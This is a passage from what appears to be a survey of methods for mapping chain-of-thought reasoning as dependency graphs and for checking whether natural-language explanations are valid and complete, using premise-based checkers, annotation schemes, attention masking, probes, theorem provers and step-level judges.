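A long chain of thought contains many rejected ideas and corrections that an entailment tree would leave out, and any step may depend on something written hundreds of sentences earlier. A dependency graph shows these connections by treating each step as a node and drawing arrows from it to the later steps that use it. Entailment trees were an earlier model for such graphs, but a dependency graph can also include steps that don't contribute to the conclusion and links that represent relations other than entailment.

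To draw a dependency graph, someone has to cut the text into steps, usually label them, and decide which earlier steps each one uses. The last task takes the most work. A trace with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps, so instead of checking every pair, researchers usually ask a language model once per step which earlier steps that step uses. Even then, the earlier steps can be too long for one prompt. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a shortlist containing the current main line of reasoning and the ends of a few side branches. This shortens the prompt, but the model can't link a step to the middle of an abandoned branch, even if the trace returns to it.

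### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, used such links to look for errors in solutions to maths problems. Their method, PARC, finds the premises of each step and then checks the step against those premises alone, so that the rest of the solution can't distract the checker. The premises should be sufficient and minimal. If F is 1 when a step can be verified and 0 when it can't, then for a step *s* with premises *P*:

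F(*s* | *P*) = 1

F(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every premise *p* in *P*

Here is a short illustration:

1. Twelve pens at £3 each cost £38.
2. Postage is £5.
3. The total is £38 + £5 = £43.

Step 3 uses steps 1 and 2 as premises. Step 1 is wrong in itself, since the pens cost £36. The addition in step 3 is correct, but one of the numbers it uses is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error. In PARC, a model checks whether each step contains a mathematical error and whether it is consistent with its premises. A program then follows the links and marks every otherwise correct step that depends on a faulty one.

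Models were good at finding premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them in grade-school problems and 90% in competition problems, although 14% and 31% of the steps it listed, respectively, weren't premises. Extra premises do little harm, but a missing one can make a sound step impossible to verify. Asking about every pair of steps separately gave worse results, because the models also marked indirectly connected steps as premises.

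The table shows how often two models classified steps correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong final answers.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution → premises only (%) | GPT-4o, whole solution → premises only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 → 88.8 | 95.8 → 94.2 |
| Wrong in itself | 60.9 → 75.3 | 48.2 → 55.1 |
| Correct, but based on a wrong step | 12.0 → 57.5 | 13.2 → 44.9 |

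The biggest gain is in the last row, where the program applies the label and the model only has to find the original error. Some of the improvement may come from PARC's simpler questions, since the model considered each error type separately under PARC but chose among all of them in a single question when given the whole solution.

Mukherjee and colleagues put the overall gain at 6 to 16 percentage points, but their full results range from a 5-point loss for the small Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems to a 17-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on grade-school problems. False alarms also increased. On competition solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. The reference labels came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, but when two of the researchers checked 71 samples, they disagreed with its premise labels on only four and its error labels on only five.

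### The labels in ReasoningFlow

PARC has only one kind of link, from premise to conclusion. That suits a tidy solution, but a model's written reasoning also includes plans, expressions of doubt and restarts. The scheme in *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) labels these steps as well. Most of its nodes are whole sentences, but a sentence that serves two purposes becomes two nodes. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" contains a calculation and a plan.

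There are eight labels for what the model writes, and a ninth, Context, for text from the user.

| Node | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Sets out what to do next |
| Fact | Recalls outside knowledge, such as a law or a constant |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may not be true |
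| Example | Gives a concrete case of a general idea |
| Reflection | Expresses a judgement or feeling about earlier steps |
| Conclusion | Gives an answer to the question, whether provisional or final |

The 14 kinds of link fall into four groups.

| Group | Links |
|---|---|
| Reason | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact*, *exemplify* |
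| Plan | *proceed* (a step to the plan it prompts), *verify* (a step to a plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to smaller plan), *backtrack* (plan to alternative plan) |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain* (a step to a comment on it) |
| Validate | *support* (a step to a later one that independently reaches the same claim), *attack* (a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it) |

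The short trace below is about the reaction of sulfuric acid with calcium hydroxide. Steps 3, 4, 5 and 7 and the equation in step 6 come from examples in the ReasoningFlow guidelines, some reworded. The rest, including how the steps fit together, was made up for illustration.

| Step | Label | Links from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance the equation for H₂SO₄ and Ca(OH)₂. | Context | None |
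| 2. Let me count the hydrogen atoms. | Planning | 1 (*proceed*) |
| 3. 2 + 2 × 2 = 6? | Reasoning | 1 (*infer*), 2 (*execute*) |
| 4. Wait, no. | Reflection | 3 (*negative*) |
| 5. H₂SO₄ has 2 and Ca(OH)₂ has 2, so the total is 4. | Reasoning | 1 (*infer*), 3 (*attack*) |
| 6. That makes two water molecules: H₂SO₄ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaSO₄ + 2 H₂O. | Conclusion | 1 and 5 (*infer*) |
| 7. I think that's it. | Reflection | 6 (*positive*) |

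Step 3 is wrong, but its only links are to the comment that rejects it and the step that corrects it, and no *infer* link leads from it towards the answer. If the model had kept the count of six, it would have needed three water molecules, and an unbroken chain of *infer* links would have led from the miscount to a wrong equation.

### How reliable the graphs are

Four of ReasoningFlow's authors annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, with two people working separately on each trace. An early version of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, generated the traces while answering questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the node labels and 0.92 for the links. This is far higher than the 0.53 for RDTE, whose annotators had the harder job of judging whether a step was valid. A colleague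 had also already cut the ReasoningFlow text into steps, so the figures don't include disagreements about where a step begins.

Lee and colleagues then used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces with 247,700 steps. The traces came from five models answering 252 questions from a maths competition, a graduate-level science test and a set of debate topics. Measured against the 31 hand-made graphs, the best model's F1 was 0.865 for node labels but only 0.646 for links. Very roughly, a third of the links were missing, wrong or mislabelled. When a person reviewed and corrected 30 of the automatic graphs, the F1 for links was 0.869 against the corrected versions. That figure may be too high, because accepting a doubtful link is easier than drawing it from scratch. For 289 of the traces, the best model for links repeatedly failed to respond, so Lee and colleagues used a weaker one with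 an F1 of 0.583.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Lee and colleagues used these links to trace what happened to each wrong step. They had a model find the errors by checking each step against nearby earlier steps in the graph, much as PARC does. For the three reasoning models, 79.6% of errors never reached the final answer, 6.0% served as premises for a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

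These are averages of six sets of results, which vary widely in size. The table includes two ordinary models for comparison.

| Model | Maths: errors | Never reach answer (%) | Lead to wrong answer (%) | Science: errors | Never reach answer (%) | Lead to wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7 | 10.6 | 3,398 | 82.8 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3 | 7.0 | 2,928 | 86.4 | 8.3 |
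| GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9 | 32.8 | 1,409 | 75.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 83 | 33.7 | 62.7 | 438 | 39.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 200 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 405 | 28.9 | 59.5 |

When every error is counted equally, 82.8% of the reasoning models' errors did not carry through to the final answer, and 11.2% led to a wrong one. The ordinary models' errors were usually more harmful, except for DeepSeek-V3's on maths.

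The poor detection of links is a concern because a missing link would make a harmful error look harmless. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the errors that seemed to lead nowhere and found that a missing link explained only 10% of them. More often, the model had switched to another strategy (40%) or corrected itself (33%). They also repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's maths traces with GPT-5.1 as the annotator. The share of errors that never reached the answer barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The first share therefore looks solid, while the second is much less certain. About a fifth of the 153 flagged errors they inspected were false alarms, which are unlikely to lead to wrong answers.

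These findings count against scores that penalize every error. Such a score would mark down the hydrogen trace for a miscount that the model corrected two steps later, and a filter that accepts only error-free traces would discard the trace. A better score would follow the *infer* links back from the answer and count only the errors it finds there. It would still count the 6.0% of errors that feed into a correct answer. Counting them makes sense for judging an explanation, because the argument contains a false step, but it makes the score a worse predictor of whether the answer is right.

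When a reasoning model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were valid. The models' comments on their steps were somewhat informative. On maths and science questions, 78% of the steps that a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it rejected. A monitor that treated every "Wait, no" as proof of an error would therefore often be wrong, since nearly half of the rejected steps were correct.

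Building these graphs requires the raw chain of thought, which the leading commercial models don't show to users. Lee and colleagues found similar patterns of links in three open-weight reasoning models. They expect other reasoning models to have similar patterns, but acknowledge that closed models might differ.

### Blocking attention to a step

A reader who links step 5 to step 3 is describing a connection in the text, but the model may have produced step 5 in some other way. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much one sentence influences another inside the model. For a finished trace, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next token. They then blocked all attention to one earlier sentence, so that later words could not draw on it directly, and recalculated the probabilities for the same text.

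KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. For probabilities *p* and *q*, it is:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Suppose the model gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1, and blocking a sentence changes both to 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. The score for the link between the blocked sentence and a later one is the average of the logarithm of the divergence over all the tokens in the later sentence.

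In one trace, the question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In sentence 12 it decided to check this, and it got 19 after converting the number to decimal. It noted the conflict in sentence 43 and explained in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. The masking scores were high for the links from sentence 12 to sentences 43 and 66, which a reader would also draw. Bogdan and colleagues also released a tool that displays traces as graphs.

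One well-chosen trace doesn't show that the method works in general. Across 20 traces, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with a second measure, based on rewriting a sentence and letting the model continue from there. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. A perfect match isn't expected, because the second measure includes indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking attention makes the model process unusual input, an objection researchers also raise against deleting words to test a highlight.

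Lee and colleagues tested whether masking scores could predict the links in ReasoningFlow, using QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on maths and science questions. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. Most of their apparent success therefore came from how close the steps were, because neighbouring sentences tend to be logically connected and also influence each other's wording. Lee and colleagues also inspected 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no link in ReasoningFlow. The annotation was wrong in 23% of these pairs, and in the rest the two steps were unconnected or only distantly connected.

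### Reading a graph from hidden states

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different method in *LLMs Think with DAGs*. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.) They trained probes, which are very simple predictors, to recover properties of a proof from a model's hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside the network. Most of their tests used ProofWriter puzzles, where the correct proof is known.

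The probes predicted three properties: depth (how far along the proof a statement comes), distance (the number of steps between two statements) and adjacency (whether one statement directly supports the other). In the proof that Charlie is quiet, "Charlie is blue" has depth 0, and the conclusions that Charlie is kind, young and quiet have depths 1, 2 and 3. "Charlie is big" is one of the given facts, but it has depth 2 because depth is counted back from the final conclusion, which is one step away. "Charlie is quiet" is adjacent to "Charlie is big" and three steps from "Charlie is blue".

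The model received the puzzle and a single statement, but no worked proof, so the probes couldn't have copied the structure from written steps. The probes worked best around layer 25 in Qwen3-14B. They did much worse when the model saw the statement without the puzzle, and failed almost completely when trained on shuffled labels. The graph also became easier to recover as the model wrote out its reasoning, but only in traces that ended in a correct answer.

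A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhong and colleagues nudged the hidden states of the smaller Qwen3-4B towards the correct graph while it was writing. Among puzzles it had got wrong, this raised the number of correct answers from 47 to 63 out of 363 attempts, and to 73 with two further nudges. Results on the other puzzles hardly changed. This is some evidence that the model uses the structure, though the effect is small. The nudge also relied on the correct proof, so it may have given the model information about the answer as well as the structure. The main comparison was with no nudge, which doesn't separate these two explanations.

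The two results concern different graphs, so they need not conflict. The probes recovered the proof of a puzzle, which is the same whatever the model writes. ReasoningFlow maps the links in a particular text, including plans, doubts and abandoned attempts. A model could represent the proof quite well even if the visible links in its text explain little about how it chose each word.

The methods also detect different things. Masking measures whether later words change when the model loses direct access to a sentence. If another sentence in between repeats the same information, the words may hardly change, even when a reader would rightly link them to the masked sentence. A probe, trained on correct examples, only has to find the information somewhere in the hidden states. The masking scores involve no such training. Zhong and colleagues also worked with short puzzles, while QwQ-32B's traces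 on the maths questions averaged about 456 steps. Neither result justifies treating a graph of the text as a diagram of the model's computation, so the title *LLMs Think with DAGs* overstates the evidence.

### Predicting failure from the shape of a graph

A graph can be useful even if it doesn't match the model's computation. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues tested whether they could detect wrong answers from the graph's shape alone in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They cut traces at words such as "Therefore" and "However", had a small Llama model label the link between each pair of steps, and merged steps that repeated each other, which can create loops. They then trained a neural network on the graphs, without any of the text, to predict whether an answer was right. The table shows its accuracy on graduate-level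 science questions.

| Model that wrote the trace | From length alone (%) | From a tree (%) | From the graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The graph's shape carries some information, but much of it is also available from the trace's length, and using a graph instead of a tree gains only about 2 points. In traces with correct answers, the predictor relied most on roughly the first fifth of the steps, which mainly state the problem and plan the solution. In traces with wrong answers, it relied more on steps in the middle that combine many earlier lines of reasoning. These patterns describe the predictor, not the model that wrote the trace. Harder questions probably produce both more tangled reasoning and more wrong answers, so untangling the reasoning might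 not reduce errors.

The graph's shape was almost useless for finding a false statement within a step. A second network, trained to classify individual steps, recognized 66.5% of the redundant ones but only 7.9% of those containing an error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. This is to be expected, because redundancy depends on how a step relates to others, while "2 + 2 × 2 = 6" can occupy the same place in a graph whether or not 6 is the right count. PARC, which lets a model read each step along with its premises, is much better suited to finding such errors.

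Graphs can also help choose or improve an answer. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) merge the graphs of five traces and write a new solution from the links that several of them share, though this could preserve a mistake that most of the traces make. Banfi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of 600 questions five times. On average, 43.2% of the answers were right. Choosing the trace with the most promising graph raised this to 54.5%, and adding a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token raised it to 56.1%. The maximum possible was 68.3%, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five.

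## Checking whether an explanation is valid and complete

The shape of a graph may indicate that an answer is wrong, but not whether the written reasons support the answer. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from the stated premises, and complete if it needs no other premises. In strict logic, an incomplete argument is also invalid because its conclusion doesn't follow without the missing premises. The premises of a valid argument needn't be true, as in the proof about the LG34 monitor. A checker can compare an explanation in any format with a gold explanation, translate it into logic and run a prover, or judge its steps one at a time.

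### Comparing the wording

BLEU, which researchers have used on both e-SNLI and GLUCOSE, starts with the explanation to be scored. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share that also occur in the gold explanation (*p*₁ to *p*₄). It then combines the four shares and applies a penalty *B* if the text is shorter than the gold one:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

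For the dog on the race track, the gold explanation was "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Without the word "not", the sentence makes the opposite claim. Yet all 8 of its words occur in the gold explanation, along with 6 of its 7 pairs, 4 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 sequences of four. The penalty for being one word short is 0.88:

100 × 0.88 × (1 × 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) ≈ 61

The sensible alternative, "The dog is at a racecourse, so it isn't at home", scores 0 because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the gold explanation. Besides using synonyms, two good explanations may give different reasons, or one may spell out a step that the other leaves to the reader. Extra references help only if one of them gives the same reason. Gold fact lists and EntailmentBank's trees have the same weakness.

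Learned scores handle synonyms better. A network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares the two lists *u* and *v*, often by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. "Racecourse" and "race track" should score close to 1, but so may two statements on the same topic that support different conclusions. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested whether software could tell if a sentence contained a particular claim. Some of the claims that weren't in the sentence came from other sentences in the same document. Distances between embeddings weren't enough to tell, while a model trained to recognize entailment was right 92.8% of the time. That model wrongly accepted 285 of the 2,156 claims that weren't in the sentence, or about 13%. It did worst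 on definitions of the form "X is a…", where it wrongly accepted 43% of them.

Both kinds of score also assume that the gold explanation is good. If it has a gap, a model can score well by reproducing the gap.

### How many gold explanations are valid

To find out how common such gaps are, Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas audited explanations from WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021). They rewrote each example as premises and a conclusion. For an e-SNLI pair labelled as entailment, the premises were the first sentence and the explanation, and the conclusion was the second sentence. For a multiple-choice question, the conclusion was the question with the correct answer filled in. Researchers then translated each example into first-order logic by hand and gave it one of five verdicts.

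| Verdict | WorldTree (%) | QASC (%) | e-SNLI (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with nothing redundant | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 | 21.9 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 | 26.0 |
| Logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 | 20.5 |

On average, 42.3% of the explanations were valid. The paper reports a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but the percentages match whole numbers out of 49 or 51, so the actual sample was probably about half that size. Two annotators agreed only 70–75% of the time. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, though the gap between QASC and e-SNLI is too large to dismiss.

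An explanation can omit a premise so small that few readers would notice. For example, one question is which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation states that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The argument works only if the environment affects *nothing but* acquired characteristics, and Valentino and colleagues accepted that reading. Even then, a proof needs another premise to connect the facts about the environment to the question about *changes* in it.

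The logical errors are more serious. One QASC question asks what group chordates belong to, and the recorded answer is vertebrates. The two supporting facts are that chordates have a closed circulatory system and that vertebrates have one too. The same reasoning would show that cats are dogs, since both have fur. The answer is also backwards, because vertebrates are a group within the chordates.

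e-SNLI's result flatters it somewhat. Half of its valid explanations contained something redundant, often because they simply repeated the conclusion, which is a valid argument but hardly an explanation. Valentino and colleagues also looked for explanations that gave no reason to prefer the correct option to another plausible one. They found this in 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample. An explanation can therefore be complete as a proof and still leave a reader wondering about option B.

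### A prover in the loop

Translating arguments by hand is slow and takes expertise. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated the work with a system called Explanation-Refiner. It combines a language model with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, and runs in a loop:

1. The model translates the explanation's facts into axioms, which the prover takes as given, and turns the premise and conclusion into a theorem.
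2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and the model corrects them.
3. The model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks it.
4. If a line of the proof fails, the model drops facts that the proof doesn't need, uses the failed line to revise the others or add new ones, and starts again.

In an easy case, the premise is that a woman is playing the violin and the conclusion is that she is playing an instrument. The explanation "A violin is an instrument" becomes:

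∀*x* (Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*))

Isabelle can then replace "violin" with "instrument" and finish the proof. Without this axiom, the proof would fail because "Violin" and "Instrument" would be unrelated symbols.

In 2025 the same group added safeguards in a new system, Faithful-Refiner, described in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. The model parses each sentence's grammar before translating it, checks words like "all" and "some", and builds the proof from an outline of the logical relations. The table shows the share of explanations the prover accepted before and after up to ten rounds of repair, in samples of 100 per dataset.

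| System and model | e-SNLI (%) | QASC (%) | WorldTree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

A third system, *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026), arranges the explanation as an entailment tree and splits its sentences into short claims. It works upwards from the leaves, so a failed proof points to one part of the tree, and the model rewrites only that part. On EntailmentBank, the share of accepted explanations rose from 17–23% to 69–79%, depending on the model. Faithful-Refiner reached 44–52% with the same five models.

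The final figures describe repaired explanations, which may differ a lot from what the annotators wrote. The system could turn 95% of the e-SNLI explanations into something provable, but that doesn't mean 95% were valid to begin with.

### Sound arguments that fail

The starting figures are also poor estimates of how many explanations were valid. In the 2021 audit, people found 38.8% of the WorldTree explanations valid, while only 2% passed the prover on GPT-4's first attempt in 2024. The samples differ, but much of this gap must come from translation. Quan and colleagues report that low starting figures were often due to syntax errors. When they used GPT-4 only for the translation and kept Llama 2 for revising the explanations and planning the proofs, the share of successful repairs on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%.

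One mistranslated sentence can spoil the result for a whole problem. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, therefore have the prover check each step separately against the statements cited for it. If a step fails, they leave it out but don't count the failure against the argument. The steps that pass then help to settle cases in which the model had answered "uncertain". Across five recent models, average accuracy on FOLIO was 88.4%, compared with 77.5% when the software translated each problem as a whole. On ProofWriter, whose sentences come from templates, translating the whole problem did just as well (97.2%, against 96.8% for checking steps separately). These scores are for answers, so they measure the quality of the explanations only indirectly.

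Another approach is to translate the same reasoning twice. *SymDiag* (2026) flags steps whose two translations have incompatible meanings, because the error may be in the translation rather than the reasoning. This doesn't help if both translations contain the same mistake.

Exceptions make commonsense rules harder to check. In *LOGicalThought*, Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate legal and medical guidelines into a logic that lets an exception override a general rule. Their software discards any rule it can't compile, which they acknowledge could remove important information. If the discarded rule is an exception, the general rule still applies where it shouldn't. They try to limit the damage by giving a language model the original claim and all the compiled rules, and letting it make the final decision.

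### Poor arguments that pass

Mistranslation can also help a bad argument pass. If a model turns a statement about some animals into "All animals are mammals", the formula is false but well formed, and it may allow a proof to succeed. Isabelle can't detect this kind of error. When Quan and colleagues removed the check on "all" and "some" from Faithful-Refiner, the share of QASC explanations that DeepSeek-V3 got past the prover rose from 90% to 93%, but the share of translations in which people found such errors also rose, by 10 points to 35%.

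An example from the same paper has a subtler fault. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that people are outside. The explanation, "A man and woman are at the park", became an axiom that *some* man and *some* woman are at *some* park. The proof failed because nothing stated that parks are outside. If the model adds that rule, and another that men are people, the conclusion follows from the axioms alone. The prover would then accept the explanation even if the premise said the couple were at home.

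Faithful-Refiner tests for contradictory axioms, from which any conclusion follows, by trying to prove "False". To measure how well the translations preserved meaning, Quan and colleagues turned the formulas back into English and calculated their cosine similarity to the original sentences. The average was 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree. Similarity scores can miss changes in meaning, however, because replacing "all" with "some" can change what a sentence means while leaving most of its wording the same.

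A repair can introduce an error even when the translation is perfect. In an example from *Decompose-and-Formalise*, Rosa's father is a building contractor, contractors oversee construction sites, and the conclusion to be proved is that Rosa's father oversees traffic. This doesn't follow, so the system adds the premise that anyone who oversees a construction site also oversees traffic. The prover then accepts the argument, even though the added premise is false.

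How often this happens depends on who checks the added premises. When people reviewed GPT-4's repaired explanations from the 2024 system, they found false statements in only about 2% of those for QASC and in none for the other two datasets. One false statement was that all tetrapods have four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods. These were explanations of correct answers, though, for which a true premise usually exists. A model can also add premises that lead to a wrong conclusion. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) even prompts a model to do this, by having it write one chain of reasoning from a premise to a claim and another from the same premise to a neutral or contradictory statement.

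Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply the idea to chains of thought and list every added premise for the reader. For each step, a solver tests whether the earlier statements entail it or contradict it. If they do neither, a model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a document or common sense. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step concludes that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The model supplies the missing premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

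age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18

If the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the solver would have found it unproved, whereas Feng and colleagues say it would have found a contradiction. The premise sets only an upper limit, and a 15-year-old is within it. A reader knows that someone born in 2005 can't be 15 in 2023, but the formula doesn't include that lower limit.

On ProofWriter, only 3.3% of the chains of thought passed without added premises, and 45.2% passed with them. Of the chains that passed, 94.1% had correct answers, compared with 75.8% of all chains. Failing is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because about 61% of the chains that failed also had correct answers. A language model, not a person, judged 90.5% of the added commonsense premises acceptable on ProofWriter and 83.9% on a set of tax-law questions, which leaves about one in six of the tax-law premises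 in doubt. Still, a reader can reject a listed premise such as the one about traffic in seconds, but might not have noticed the gap if the premise had not been listed.

### Judging one step at a time

Some steps can be checked without a gold explanation or a full translation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic or rerunning the tools a model used. Most commonsense steps can't be checked this way, so a person or a model has to judge them.

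Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, reviewed the many scores for such judgements and grouped their criteria under four headings.

| Criterion | Question about the step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it agree with the question and any supplied evidence? | Einstein died in 1965, when the evidence gives 1955 |
| Validity | Is the inference or calculation free of errors? | Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, so he died in 1965 |
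| Coherence | Have the earlier steps supplied what it needs? | "Next, we add 42 to 16", when nothing has explained the 42 |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct answer? | A true remark about Einstein's violin |

The difference between validity and coherence matters most for incomplete explanations. If someone deletes the third step of a correct solution, Lee and Hockenmaier would still call the fourth step valid, because a reader can eventually derive it from what remains, but no longer coherent. Under the 2021 audit's criteria, a missing premise would have made the explanation invalid. Coherence is also partly subjective. One group of annotators considered "A part of something is present in that something" a necessary step, while another group working with similar material did not.

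Utility is the easiest of the four to measure without human labels. One method compares the probability that a model gives the correct answer *a* to a question *q* with and without the text *t*:

utility = log *g*(*a* | *q*, *t*) − log *g*′(*a* | *q*)

If the text raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59. A step that just states the answer would score very well, as the CoS-E explanations did. Utility is also a poor substitute for validity. In one set of olympiad-level maths problems, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an invalid step. Scoring models trained to predict whether a step would lead to the correct answer were much worse at finding invalid steps than models trained on human judgements of validity.

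For REVEAL, a dataset that Jacovi and colleagues released in 2024, people labeled whether the steps in models' answers to questions from four commonsense benchmarks were relevant, supported by evidence and logically correct. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, how well a model judged groundedness on REVEAL was a poor predictor of how well it judged validity. A model trained on ordinary entailment pairs did well on groundedness but was more than 10 points behind prompted language models on validity. This is a reason to be careful with the 92.8% from *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, because finding a claim in a sentence is closer to a test of groundedness, and a judge that does it well may still be poor at spotting a bad inference.

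Results for inferences are lower and less settled. GPT-4o missed nearly half of the faulty steps in PARC's grade-school problems, and the newer models that judged King and colleagues' confidence graphs disagreed widely. A single accuracy figure for model judges would hide this variation.

The judge's instructions also matter. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) prompts a model to check every step of a chain of thought, then score the whole chain from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. A factuality score of 4 indicates minor errors but doesn't identify which step contains them. The judge also receives the gold answer, which may lead it to overrate weak arguments for that answer, as people can. Judges also need to distinguish corrected mistakes from those the answer depends on. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing scores were not designed for traces in which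 a model expresses doubt about its own reasoning and backtracks.

### One gap in three formats

The example of the couple on the park bench shows how these checks depend on the explanation's format. The explanations below are made up, and all of them leave out the premise that the bench is in a park. Park benches usually are in parks, but a shop that sells them may have one indoors.

**Prose:** A man and a woman are sitting on a park bench. Parks are outside, so people are outside.

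**Fact list:** (1) A man and a woman are sitting on a park bench. (2) Parks are outside. (3) Men and women are people.

**Tree:** 1 + 2 → The man and woman are outside. That + 3 → People are outside.

Suppose the gold prose explanation is "The bench is in a park, and parks are outside", and the gold list and tree also include the missing fact.

| Format | Comparison with the gold version | Prover | Judge of each step |
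|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Probably misses the gap | Catches it if the translation adds nothing | May well miss it |
| Fact list | Catches it | Catches it, but not at a particular step | Misses it |
| Tree | Catches it | Catches it at the first step | Catches it if the standard is strict |

The prose contains seven of the ten words in its gold explanation and lacks only "the", "is" and "in". No word-overlap score would identify a missing premise from the absence of those words. Comparing the list with the gold list makes the missing fact obvious. But if the gold list had been written for adults, it might have left out the same fact, and the comparison would not reveal the omission.

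A judge who checks the facts in the list one at a time will approve all three, because each is true and none is an inference. With the tree, the judge has to assess the inference that the couple are outside because they are sitting on a park bench and parks are outside. This step might pass under Weir and colleagues' RDTE rubric, which tolerates minor omissions, but a strict judge would reject it.

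The prover should reject all three versions if the translation keeps "on a park bench" separate from "in a park". A careless translator could treat the two as the same, most easily in the prose version, where the sentence goes directly from the bench to the parks. If the prover rejects the argument, a repair loop will probably add the premise "Anyone on a park bench is in a park", and the prover will then accept the argument on the next round. Someone who knows that the bench is in a shop would have to read the new premise to find the error.

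## Testing whether an explanation reflects how the model got its answer

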